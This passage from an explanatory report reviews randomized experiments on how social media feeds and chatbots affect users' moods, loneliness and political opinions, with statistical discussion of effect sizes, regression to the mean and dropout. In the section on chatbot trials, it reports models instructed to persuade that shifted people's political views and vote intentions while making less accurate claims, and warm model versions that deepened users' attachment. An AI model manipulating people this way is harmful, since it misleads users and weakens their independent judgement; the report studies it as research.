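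With a standard error of 0.46 for warmth, which people rated from 0 to 10, the weekly question could have detected only a large change. If the estimate is in points on that scale, the minimum detectable effect is 1.3 points, or 13 points out of 100. That is four times the largest change in warmth in the X experiment. The weekly questions were also timed less usefully, because they appeared on whichever platform the person opened first, whereas Piccardi and colleagues placed theirs next to the spot where a hostile post had been removed or added. A short-term question has an advantage only if people answer it often enough and soon after the thing that is supposed to affect them.

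### Current opinions and party loyalties

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta ran several large experiments on Facebook and Instagram. In one, some users got a mostly chronological feed in place of the algorithmic one. According to Cunningham and colleagues, this cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months, and raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by 70% and 20% respectively. Other experiments removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources. These experiments substantially changed what people saw, but none had a detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes. Cunningham and colleagues put the effects on such broad measures below 0.05 SD over six weeks.

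Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for these null results in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. About a quarter were already using the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure the effect of turning the algorithm on as well as off.

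Turning it off changed no political attitude, as in the Meta studies. Turning it on did. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm moved in a conservative direction:

| Measure | Effect of turning the algorithm on |
|---|---|
| Use of X | +0.14 SD |
| Priority given to conservative policy issues | +0.11 SD |
| Belief that criminal investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 SD |
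| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 SD |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | −0.004 SD, not significant |
| Low well-being | +0.03 SD, not significant |

The algorithm showed people more posts from conservative activists, and some users began to follow those accounts. People who turned the algorithm off kept following the accounts they already had, so part of its influence stayed in their feeds. This would explain why removing an algorithm has less effect than adding one. It also gives a concrete example of the error Cunningham and colleagues warn about, because the Meta experiments only removed the algorithm from people already used to it. The explanation isn't certain, because people who had chosen a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the study did not measure, such as how much control they want over what they see.

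Changing the feed moved opinions on the news but not feelings about the parties. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that partisanship and affective polarization are too rigid to change over short periods. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, adds in its summary of the study that deeper political identities may take much longer than several weeks to change. This fits the panel surveys described earlier, in which party identification was the most consistent of the political answers.

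Rigidity can't be the whole explanation, because Piccardi and colleagues changed how warmly people felt towards the other party in a week. Their extension targeted posts that attack the other party, and the thermometer measures warmth towards that party. X's own algorithm mainly changed which topics and voices people saw, and people's answers changed on those topics. In both cases, the answers that changed were to questions close in subject to the posts that had changed.

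The null result on polarization is also closer to the other results than it looks. Its p-value implies a standard error of about 0.018 SD, so the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.04 to 0.03 SD, which would include an effect as small as the one in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. The experiment does show that party feelings moved much less than an index of all the questions on policy and current news, which shifted by 0.12 SD. The well-being estimate is less precise and allows for a loss of up to about 0.10 SD.

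### Leaving the platform altogether

Leaving a platform is a much larger intervention than any change in ranking. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) recruited 2,743 Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections. About 61% were willing to leave Facebook for four weeks for less than $102, and the researchers paid a randomly chosen group of them to do so. More than 90% of that group complied, which freed an average of 60 minutes a day.

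News knowledge fell by 0.19 SD, and an index of political polarization fell by 0.16 SD. The index includes exposure to polarizing news, which is bound to fall when people lose a source of it. Views on policy issues also became less polarized, but the drop in affective polarization was not significant. As on X, views on issues responded more clearly than feelings about the parties.

An index of well-being rose by 0.09 SD, with significant improvements in happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety. The researchers also sent brief daily text messages asking how people were doing, and those answers improved too little to be significant. This is the reverse of the expected pattern, in which daily reports would respond more than judgements about life as a whole.

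One possible reason is that participants knew what they had given up. Someone who has just spent a month without Facebook may look back and decide that life is better, even if few single days felt different. About 80% of these participants agreed that leaving had been good for them. Allcott and colleagues looked for signs that people were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted and found none, but participants still knew they had left Facebook, whereas a new ranking is much easier to hide. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, 74% of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience. Users who don't notice a change have no such reason to revise their view of their lives.

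Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues later ran a larger experiment before the 2020 election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users (*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, 2025). They paid 27% of the users to deactivate their accounts for six weeks and the rest to do so for one week, so both groups knew they were in a study about leaving. Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

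Five extra weeks away from Facebook improved an index of these answers by 0.060 SD, and the same time away from Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. The Instagram result was statistically significant before correcting for the study's many outcomes, but not after. In exploratory analyses, leaving Facebook had larger effects on people over 35, and leaving Instagram had larger effects on women aged 18 to 24. People who left Instagram spent the saved time on other phone apps, so the comparison is largely between Instagram and those apps.

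Scales of emotional state can register larger changes than the 0.06 SD improvement from leaving Facebook. Allcott and colleagues cite a review in which psychological interventions improved emotional state by 0.27 SD on average. The small effects of leaving are therefore evidence about social media's influence, and a rough guide to what a ranking change can achieve. If a new ranking removed a tenth of the harm that people escape by leaving Facebook, their emotional state would improve by 0.006 SD. Without a baseline survey, an experiment would need about 436,000 people in each group to detect that. A good ranking might exceed 0.06 SD by adding benefits that leaving cannot, such as more contact with friends, but a team that expects this is expecting the ranking to do more good than removing Facebook did.

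### Do narrow questions move more?

The table runs from questions about the moment to questions about lasting attitudes. Effects are in SDs unless it gives another unit.

| Type of measure | Experiment | Length of change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings while scrolling | Hostile posts on X, Piccardi and colleagues | 7 days | Anger and sadness moved by 4–5 points of 100 |
| | Five rankers, Stray and colleagues | Weekly questions over several months | No detectable effect, few answers |
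| Mood reported each day | Leaving Facebook in 2018, Allcott and colleagues | 4 weeks | Better, not significant |
| Recent experiences on the platform | Five rankers, Stray and colleagues | Up to 4.5 months | 0.038 worse |
| | Hidden likes on Instagram, in Cunningham and colleagues | Not given | Negative comparison down 2% |
| Satisfaction with the platform | Facebook's 2018 ranking, in Cunningham and colleagues | Not given | Users at highest level up 0.5% |
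| Knowledge of recent news | Five rankers, Stray and colleagues | Up to 4.5 months | No detectable effect |
| | Leaving Facebook in 2018, Allcott and colleagues | 4 weeks | 0.19 lower |
| Mood over recent weeks | Five rankers, Stray and colleagues | Up to 4.5 months | No detectable effect |
| | Leaving Facebook or Instagram in 2020, Allcott and colleagues | 5 extra weeks | 0.060 and 0.041 better |
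| Opinions on current issues | X's algorithm turned on, Gauthier and colleagues | 7 weeks | 0.08–0.12 more conservative |
| Well-being, including life satisfaction | Leaving Facebook in 2018, Allcott and colleagues | 4 weeks | 0.09 better |
| Feelings about the parties | Hostile posts on X, Piccardi and colleagues | 7 days | 2.1–2.5 points of 100, measured afterwards |
| | Five rankers, Stray and colleagues | Up to 4.5 months | 0.027 less polarized |
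| | X's algorithm turned on, Gauthier and colleagues | 7 weeks | No detectable effect |
| | Meta's 2020 studies, in Cunningham and colleagues | 6 weeks | Below 0.05 |
| Trust in people generally | Five rankers, Stray and colleagues | Up to 4.5 months | 0.062 higher |

The effects do not shrink steadily from top to bottom because their size depends more on how much each experiment changed people's use of social media. This is why leaving Facebook changed life satisfaction, while new feed rankings barely changed reports of recent experience.

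Within single experiments, the evidence for asking about recent experience is mixed. The main support comes from the effects on anger and sadness that showed up only in the feed, and from the hidden-likes test. The daily text messages are evidence against it, and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge is neutral. The workshop's participants have seen many more experiments than they could publish, so their shared impression deserves some weight. But platforms can detect tiny shifts in narrow measures, and the impression that these measures "move" may partly reflect how often platforms ask about them.

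The evidence better supports a different rule, that answers to a question are more likely to change if its subject is close to what the system changed. Showing people less hostility towards the other party in their feeds made them warmer towards that party, and an algorithm that showed more posts from conservative activists shifted opinions on the news. Both outcomes are attitudes rather than reports of recent experience. A close subject does not guarantee a change, since Add News did not improve news knowledge. Under this rule, broad measures such as WHO-5 are less likely to change because most of what they cover has little to do with a feed.

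## What chatbots have moved

Answers tend to change when a question's subject is close to what the system changed. Chatbot trials test this rule more precisely than feed experiments do, because researchers can set how a model talks and then ask the same people about the model, their mood after a conversation, and their lives offline.

### Warm and cold versions of one model

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the warmth of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. They trained a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts the model's internal activity. Adding it made the model warmer, more humorous, more interested in the user and more likely to claim feelings, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five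 strengths of the vector. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half of the participants discussed personal matters and the other half discussed British policy debates.

The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones, which had about 800 users each.

| Measure | What it asks about | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|---|
| More like a friend than a tool | The model | +14.5 points of 100 |
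| Feeling understood | The model | +10.3 points |
| Engaging | The model | +7.4 points |
| Sad that the week's conversations are over (separation distress) | The model | +6.0 points |
| Helpful | The model | +0.2 points, not significant |
| AI is actually conscious | AI in general | +4.9 points |
| Mood after a conversation | The person, at that moment | +2.5 points |
| Social health | The person's life | +0.04 SD, not significant |
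| Emotional health | The person's life | 0.00 SD |

Most opinions of the model changed clearly, but opinions of its helpfulness did not. This exception is useful because the steering vector changed the model's manner and not the quality of its help. If people had simply rated a likeable model higher on everything, they would have rated it more helpful too.

The effects also changed over repeated conversations. The warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. The boost to mood also faded, while separation distress grew. A team that asked only about the first conversation would have overestimated how much people enjoy a warm chatbot and missed their attachment to it.

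Beliefs about AI consciousness are broader than opinions of one model, yet they shifted within a month. In a parallel trial, 1,506 people had one session with the model and answered the same questions about a month later. Their beliefs showed no such effect, so repeated contact seems necessary for the shift. A belief about AI consciousness is a lasting attitude in the sense used earlier, but it is still about AI.

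### A precise null and an insensitive scale

The emotional health score comes mainly from questions on depression, anxiety and general well-being, including the WHO-5. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between warm and cold versions runs from −0.05 to 0.05 SD. That implies a standard error of about 0.026 SD and a minimum detectable effect of 0.07 SD. Adjusting for starting scores roughly halved the interval's width.

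When a trial finds no effect, a narrow interval rules out too few participants as the explanation, but it cannot by itself rule out an insensitive scale. If the researchers had asked participants how tall they were, the difference between groups would have been almost exactly zero, with a tiny interval, whatever the chatbot had done to their emotional health.

To separate the two explanations, let k be the share of a real change that reaches the score:

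measured effect = k × true effect

The range of true effects that fits the data is then the measured interval divided by k.

| Share of a real change that reaches the score (k) | True effects that fit the data |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.05 to 0.05 SD |
| 0.5 | −0.10 to 0.10 SD |
| 0.2 | −0.25 to 0.25 SD |
| 0 | Any |

Sample size determines the width of the interval but doesn't provide evidence about k. The best evidence is a case in which the same score did change, and Kirk and colleagues' trial contains one. After a month, people who had discussed personal matters scored 0.06 SD lower on emotional health than people who had discussed policy (interval −0.11 to −0.01). The same questions, put to the same people in the same weeks, showed a difference between topics but not between styles.

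This makes little real change the more likely explanation for the zero result. The support is not overwhelming, because the effect of topic was only just significant and would be hard to repeat in a trial of this size. But similar scales moved by 0.27 SD on average in the review of psychological interventions mentioned earlier. Even if the scale had registered only a fifth of an effect that large, the result would have fallen just outside the interval.

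The trial shows that warmth made little difference to emotional health. Both groups talked to a chatbot every weekday, so comparing them cannot show whether the conversations themselves had an effect.

Other null results from chatbot trials are less informative:

| Trial | Outcome | Estimate | What the trial could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm or cold style | Emotional health after 4 weeks | 0.00 SD | Interval −0.05 to 0.05 |
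| One session of personal advice | Combined well-being score after 2–3 weeks | −0.02 | Interval −0.07 to 0.04 |
| Two weeks without AI | Emotional state 2 weeks later | 0.08 SD | Interval about −0.07 to 0.22 |
| Companion chatbot or word games | Loneliness after 3 weeks | Not significant | Could reliably find only about 0.45 SD |

### Two weeks without AI

In the third of these trials, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They asked half to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the other half for one day, so both groups knew they were in a study about abstaining. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and a fifth had never used AI for social purposes.

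Two weeks without AI lowered loneliness by 0.10 SD compared with the one-day group. In-person contact rose by 0.18 SD and the sense of having social support by 0.10 SD, while working time did not change detectably. Two weeks after the trial, the two-week group was still less lonely, by 0.16 SD. But Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on emotional state during the two weeks or afterwards.

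Loneliness usually changes more slowly than mood, so this result counts against a rule that passing states always respond before lasting ones. The topic of each scale's questions explains the pattern better. Some participants said they asked friends, relatives or colleagues for things they would otherwise have asked ChatGPT for, such as recipes or ideas for work. More contact with other people should affect loneliness before it affects cheerfulness. In an exploratory analysis, people who socialised more and enjoyed it more after one week tended to be less lonely after two.

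The null result for emotional state is weak evidence of no effect. Zhao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, and the p-value for loneliness implies a standard error of about 0.045 SD. If they measured emotional state equally precisely, they would have had about a three-in-four chance of missing an improvement of 0.06 SD, the effect of leaving Facebook. At the follow-up, loneliness improved by an estimated 0.16 SD and emotional state by an estimated 0.08 SD, but these estimates are too imprecise to show that one improved more than the other.

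The loneliness result also warrants caution. It is smaller than the effect the trial could reliably detect, and statistically significant estimates below that size tend to be too large. Dropout was higher in the one-day group (26%) than in the two-week group (14%), perhaps because the two-week group stood to earn $80 for complying and the one-day group less than $6. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they reweighted the data to account for the difference in dropout. Participants also knew what they had given up, as in the Facebook trials.

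### Advice, voices and companions

Some people follow a chatbot's advice without their well-being scores changing. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British adults each had one 20-minute conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Eight groups discussed their health, career or relationships with versions of the model that had been given different instructions, and a ninth talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group.

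Luettgau and colleagues combined many questionnaires, including the WHO-5 and scales of depression and anxiety, into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, the score was 0.09 lower in the advice groups than in the hobby group. By the follow-up, the difference was −0.02, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04. The score evidently responds to a single conversation, and the later null result is fairly precise.

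Even so, the trial couldn't show whether following advice helps. In the advice groups, people who followed it gained 0.11 more than people who did not. Personal conversations led 16 more people in every hundred to follow advice, so if following it caused the extra gain, the average difference between groups would be 0.16 × 0.11, or about 0.02, which is well within the interval. But the advice may not have caused the extra gain, because people who act on suggestions may differ in motivation from those who don't. People who followed advice about hobbies showed the same pattern.

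Between 6% and 8% of participants in the trial got worse on depression or anxiety by an amount that clinicians count as reliable. The rate was about the same in the hobby group, but a company that had surveyed only its own users might have blamed the chatbot.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week experiment that assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Participants used text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and talked about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. The paper's March 2025 version reports that loneliness was 0.03 to 0.04 lower with either voice than with text. If these are points on the loneliness scale, which runs from 1 to 4, the differences are about 0.05 SD.

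Those estimates hold usage time constant, although the voices led people to talk for longer. Adjusting for something the treatment changed can create or hide a difference, so these are not purely randomised comparisons. A revised abstract reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. In both versions, people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, including more loneliness. But participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may talk to chatbots for longer. Loneliness also fell slightly across the whole sample, but this is weak evidence that chatbots reduce it because everyone had one.

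The topic of conversation may matter, since personal topics went with worse scores in all three trials that varied it: lower emotional health after a month in Kirk and colleagues' trial, lower well-being straight after the conversation in Luettgau and colleagues', and more loneliness in the first version of Fang and colleagues' results. Each effect is small, and the last may not be real. Talking about problems may lower people's mood, or may just bring the problems to mind when they answer the survey.

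Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 Americans to ten minutes a day of either Replika, a popular companion app, or word games, for 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, neither loneliness nor social health differed significantly between the groups, even though companion chatbots, which people use for company, should be the most likely to affect loneliness.

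With about 78 people per group and no adjustment for starting scores, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.45 SD or more. That is more than four times the effect that Zhao and colleagues found, so the trial might well have missed a worthwhile change in loneliness caused by Replika. The groups differed on only one measure. On days 7 and 14, Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support "right now", averaging about 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, against 1.5 among people playing word games. By day 21 the difference was no longer significant. This fits a passing state that responds early and fades, although a small trial with several measures and survey dates will produce some differences by chance.

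### Why one app did better

Unlike the studies above, which found small or null effects, one trial found improvements on many measures. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested an app called Flourish with 486 students at three American colleges. Its chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, asks users how they feel, talks with them and suggests activities such as keeping a journal or complimenting someone. One group was told to use the app at least twice a week for six weeks, while the other stayed on a waiting list.

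By week six, positive affect (feelings such as calm and energy) was 0.33 SD higher in the app group than in the waitlist group. Loneliness fell faster in the app group, and belonging and resilience improved. Mindfulness and flourishing, a broad scale of meaning, engagement and relationships, stayed level among app users but declined in the waitlist group. A before-and-after survey of only app users would have missed these two effects. Negative affect, depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly.

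The gain in positive affect may be smaller than 0.33 SD. In the statistical model, the gap between groups widened by 0.22 points from one survey to the next, or 0.66 points over the trial. The reported gap at week six was 1.09 points. If that is 0.33 SD, then 0.66 points is 0.20 SD, and the other 0.43 points may have been there at the start. Several of the other results were only just significant. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third advises it and owns shares.

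Three differences from the other trials could explain the better results: the app's purpose, the waitlist control and the choice of scales.

An app's effect on loneliness probably depends on its purpose. Flourish nudges people towards others, whereas Zhao and colleagues' participants seem to have used ChatGPT partly in place of asking others. The two trials therefore don't conflict, even though using Flourish lowered loneliness and so did giving up ChatGPT. The amount of use is a poor explanation, because Cachia and colleagues describe typical use as 5 to 20 minutes a week, less than the 25 to 50 minutes in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

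The waitlist control probably accounts for a good part of the gain in the Flourish trial, because the benefits of having something new to do, receiving attention and expecting to feel better all count as effects of the app. By contrast, Kirk and colleagues compared two chatbots, and Guingrich and Graziano gave their control group a daily game. Kirk and colleagues' data also give a rough idea of what happens when the comparison group has little contact with a chatbot. After a month, emotional health was 0.09 SD higher among people who had discussed policy with the model every weekday than among people who had talked to it once. For personal topics the difference was 0.01 SD. Both figures are weak evidence, because the researchers did not randomise people between these two trials and the interval printed for the first figure (0.08 to 0.25) doesn't fit the estimate. Still, both are well below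 0.20 SD, which suggests that contact with a chatbot is not enough to explain the whole gain.

Neither trial had much effect on depression or anxiety, and students who mostly start without serious symptoms have little room to improve on those measures. Flourish increased positive feelings, which Kirk and colleagues measured through the WHO-5 but then merged with depression and anxiety, which could dilute an effect. If positive feelings had risen by 0.20 SD and made up half of the combined score, that score would have risen by about 0.10 SD. That is still outside Kirk and colleagues' interval, so the choice of scale can't fully explain the difference between the trials either.

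The results so far support using positive affect to evaluate an app like Flourish, but they do not show how much of the change comes from the AI. A trial that compared Flourish with an ordinary chatbot and scored positive and negative feelings separately would resolve much of this uncertainty.

### Opinions on single issues

The largest changes come from trials in which the chatbot tried to change the same answer that researchers measured. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about one issue on a scale from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statements again. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The control group had no persuasive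 conversation.

In the last experiment, leading models of the time shifted opinions by about 9 to 12 points. Conversation shifted opinions more than a 200-word message written by the same model, by about 3 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 for GPT-4.5. Telling models to supply facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so a higher score on an opinion scale doesn't show that people are better informed.

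One month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. The comparison with the written message implies an immediate effect of about 10 points, so about 4 points were left. Later models may do better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested AI against elite debaters, including four world champions.

Voting intentions also moved. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), people talked with a model that argued for one of two leading candidates. The table shows how many more people said they would vote for a candidate after the model argued for that candidate than after it argued for the opponent.

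| Election | Candidate | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Kamala Harris | 3.1 percentage points |
| | Donald Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | Mark Carney | 8.4 |
| | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025, first round | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 |

These figures compare two opposing campaigns, so they are larger than the effect of one conversation compared with none. In the study's peer review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), a referee summarizes the American results as a shift in candidate preference of a few points out of 100, with about a third left after a month. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects outside an experiment could differ.

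The American data also show a clear ceiling effect. At least half of Trump's supporters had already put their chance of voting at 100% before the conversation. Among Harris supporters who started below 100%, the stated chance of voting was 5.2 points higher after a pro-Harris conversation than after a pro-Trump one. Among those who started at 100%, the difference was only 0.5 points. For Trump supporters, a pro-Trump conversation had an advantage of 4.0 points among those who started below 100% and 0.8 points among those who started at 100%.

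Chatbots can also reduce conspiracy beliefs, another narrow target. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that conversations with a chatbot reduce these beliefs even when people think they are talking to a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, report that health-related conspiracy beliefs fall despite, not because of, people knowing they are talking to an AI. Trust in machines therefore seems a poor explanation for the effect.

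These results don't show that chatbots change ideology or party identity, since someone can change their mind about a candidate or a tax and still call themselves a conservative. Hackenburg and colleagues recorded ideology and party identity, but used them to tailor the arguments. The main outcomes in Lin and colleagues' trials were candidate preference, vote choice and likelihood of voting.

A single conversation might do little to a broader measure. Suppose a researcher measures ideology by averaging 20 issue questions, each scored from 0 to 100, and a chatbot shifts one of them by 10 points. The average moves by 0.5 points. If people's averages have an SD of 20 points, that is 0.025 SD, and a trial without a baseline survey would need about 25,000 people per group to detect it. A month later, with 40% of the shift left, the trial would need about 157,000 per group.

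Repeated persuasion could add up. If a chatbot moved all 20 answers in the same direction and 40% of each shift lasted, the average would still differ by 4 points, or 0.2 SD, a month later. On X, turning the algorithm on shifted opinions on several current issues but hardly changed partisanship. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study debated policy with a chatbot for a month, a good opportunity to test whether ideology changed, but the main results do not include ideology.

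### Which measures moved

The evidence on life satisfaction has a similar gap. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a two-wave survey of people who use character chatbots, includes one life satisfaction question but averages it with five others on feelings, loneliness and social ties. None of the well-being trials above gives a separate result for life satisfaction in its main findings. The table therefore distinguishes measures that did not change from measures with no result.

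| Measure | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Moved** | | |
| Opinions of the chatbot | Up to 14.5 points of 100 between styles | Kirk and colleagues |
| Belief that AI is conscious | 4.9 points higher with a warm style | Kirk and colleagues |
| Mood or well-being right after a conversation | Better with a warm style, worse after personal advice than hobby talk | Kirk and colleagues; Luettgau and colleagues |
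| Positive affect over six weeks | 0.33 SD higher at the end, against a waiting list | Cachia and colleagues |
| In-person contact | 0.18 SD more without AI | Zhao and colleagues |
| Loneliness | 0.10 SD lower without AI; lower with Flourish; no detectable effect of Replika | Zhao and colleagues; Cachia and colleagues; Guingrich and Graziano |
| Opinion on one political issue | About 9–12 points of 100 at once; for GPT-4o, 36–42% of the effect left after a month | Hackenburg and colleagues |
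| Vote choice | 2–10 percentage points between opposing conversations | Lin and colleagues |
| **Did not move detectably** | | |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD between styles, a precise null | Kirk and colleagues |
| Well-being 2–3 weeks after advice | −0.02 against hobby talk, a fairly precise null | Luettgau and colleagues |
| Depression, anxiety and stress | No significant effect of Flourish | Cachia and colleagues |
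| Emotional state without AI | No significant effect, an imprecise null | Zhao and colleagues |
| **No separate result in the main findings** | | |
| Life satisfaction | At most one part of a combined score | Well-being trials |
| Left-right ideology | Background information only | Persuasion trials |
| Party identity | Background information only | Persuasion trials |

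## Tracing a change in scores to the system and to its actions

Most of the trials described so far compared randomly assigned groups. A company often starts with weaker evidence, such as a chart of its users' average scores over time. If the scores rise, the company has to find out whether its chatbot caused the rise. To train the chatbot to raise scores further, the company also has to find out which of the chatbot's actions were responsible, which is much harder.

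### Why scores can rise on their own

Suppose the team offers a new coaching mode in January to users with low scores on the Satisfaction With Life Scale. These users average 20 points, compared with 27 for all users. By April, their average has risen to 22.5. With an SD of 6.5, this is a rise of 0.38 SD, which is larger than the Flourish app's effect on positive affect.

Much of this rise comes from regression to the mean. As noted earlier, people selected for low scores tend to score higher the next time, because part of what lowered their scores was temporary. If r is the correlation between the two surveys, then without any real change:

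expected second score = overall average + r × (first score − overall average)

With r = 0.80, the invited users should average 27 + 0.80 × (20 − 27) = 21.4 in April. Suppose also that spring adds half a point to everyone's score, and that a tax rebate in March adds another 0.3.

| Source of the rise | Points |
|---|---|
| Regression to the mean | 1.4 |
| Spring | 0.5 |
| Tax rebate | 0.3 |
| Coaching mode | 0.3 |
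| Total | 2.5 |

The team sees only the total. It could estimate the first row from the correlation, but it can't separate the other three because every invited user experienced the same spring and received the same rebate. If the team had invited its most satisfied users instead, regression to the mean would have lowered their scores, and a harmless feature might have looked damaging.

### Comparing with people who did not get the change

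Choosing at random which low-scoring users get the coaching mode solves this problem. The two groups will then be alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, and spring, the rebate and regression to the mean will affect both.

| | January | April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching mode | 20.0 | 22.5 | +2.5 |
| No coaching mode | 20.2 | 22.4 | +2.2 |
| Difference | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.3 |

Subtracting one group's change from the other's gives the effect, 0.3 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the small gap the groups happened to have in January and everything that changed for both by April.

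The method assumes that without the coaching mode both groups would have changed by the same amount. Random assignment makes this true on average. Without random assignment, the assumption can be badly wrong. If the team compared its invited users with ordinary users who started at 27, the ordinary users would gain only the 0.8 points from spring and the rebate. The estimated effect would be 2.5 − 0.8 = 1.7 points, of which 1.4 is regression to the mean.

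A holdout continues a randomised comparison for months or years, and the result can reverse in that time. Cunningham and colleagues describe how Facebook gave a random group of users a ranking formula with fewer quality terms, such as those demoting clickbait. After one month these users were more active than others, viewing about 0.4% more posts. After two years they were less active. At YouTube, demoting "trashy" videos cut watch time by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months watch time had risen above that of a holdout group. Both examples concern activity rather than survey answers, but scores on a scale could follow the same pattern if people first enjoy a feature and later tire of it.

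Stray and colleagues combined random assignment with difference-in-differences in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Their model for survey answers extends the table to three surveys:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + βDᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Y is person i's answer in survey t. α is the person's usual level, and δ is the shift everyone shares at that survey, such as a change in mood before the election. D is 0 until the person's new feed starts and 1 afterwards, β is the effect of the new feed, and ε is everything else. With two groups and two surveys, β is the 0.3 in the corner of the table. People who answered only one survey don't affect the estimate of β, because α can match a single answer exactly, so the estimate depends on who answered more than once.

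### People who stop answering

Of the 17,095 people who installed the Challenge's browser extension, Stray and colleagues analysed the 9,386 who completed at least one survey and kept the extension for at least a week. The final survey had 3,739 responses, or 22% of the number of installations.

The first loss can't have made the groups different, except by chance, because the new feeds started only after a baseline period of about two weeks, and people who removed the extension in the first week had not yet seen one. *The Online Laboratory* (2010), a paper on running experiments over the internet, recommends starting with a phase that is the same for everyone, so that people likely to quit do so before the treatments differ. The effect on polarization also hardly changed when Stray and colleagues required people to keep the extension for two days or two weeks instead of one week. The early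 loss does limit whom the results describe, since only 3.7% of the people who completed the screening survey ended up in the sample.

Dropout after the feeds began to differ could bias the comparison. About 53% of the sample completed at least one of the two later surveys. This rate was 0.3 percentage points higher with a new feed than without (standard error 1.2). The 95% confidence interval, about −2 to +3 points, rules out a large difference in how many people dropped out.

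*Correcting Attrition Bias using Changes-in-Changes* (2022) points out that equal dropout rates don't rule out a difference in who dropped out if a treatment can make some people more likely to leave and others less likely. A new feed might annoy some people into leaving and persuade others to stay, and the two effects could cancel out.

Suppose that 5% of the people who would otherwise have answered leave because the new feed irritates them, and that an equal number who would otherwise have left stay because they like it. If the feed made the first group 0.3 SD more polarized and the second 0.3 SD less, this exchange would lower the average among those who answered by 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 SD. That is as large as the Challenge's whole effect on polarization, and the completion rates would be identical. But the reactions would have to be about ten times as large as the average effect, so this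 explanation is possible but not likely.

Ghanem, Hirshleifer and Ortiz-Becerra (2022), in *Testing Attrition Bias in Field Experiments*, reviewed 96 field experiments in economics and found that researchers usually test whether dropout rates are equal, which does not in general show whether the comparison is valid. They recommend instead comparing baseline outcomes, such as starting scores, across four groups: those who stayed and those who left, with and without the treatment. They illustrate this with Progresa, a Mexican programme that paid poor families whose children attended school.

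| Baseline outcome | Stayed, programme | Stayed, no programme | Left, programme | Left, no programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children in school | 87.8% | 87.4% | 61.5% | 60.5% |
| Adults in paid work | 46.3% | 46.8% | 47.2% | 48.6% |

For school enrolment, the two groups that stayed in the study had been alike, and so had the two that left. Comparing families with and without the programme therefore looks sound for those who stayed. But children who left had been much less likely to attend school, so the result may not hold for them. For paid work, all four groups had been similar, so the estimate plausibly applies to everyone.

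In a related check, Stray and colleagues combined gender, race, education, party, income, earlier social media use and earlier polarization into one score for how likely each person was to answer. The score predicted answering about equally well with and without a new feed, which gives some reassurance about the comparison. But it clearly predicted answering, so people who answered differed from people who didn't, although the paper's main text describes them as not significantly different. The safest reading is that the results hold for the kind of person who answers later surveys. Even this assumes that the people who left would have changed in the same way as those who stayed, which no baseline data can test.

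### When one person's feed affects another's

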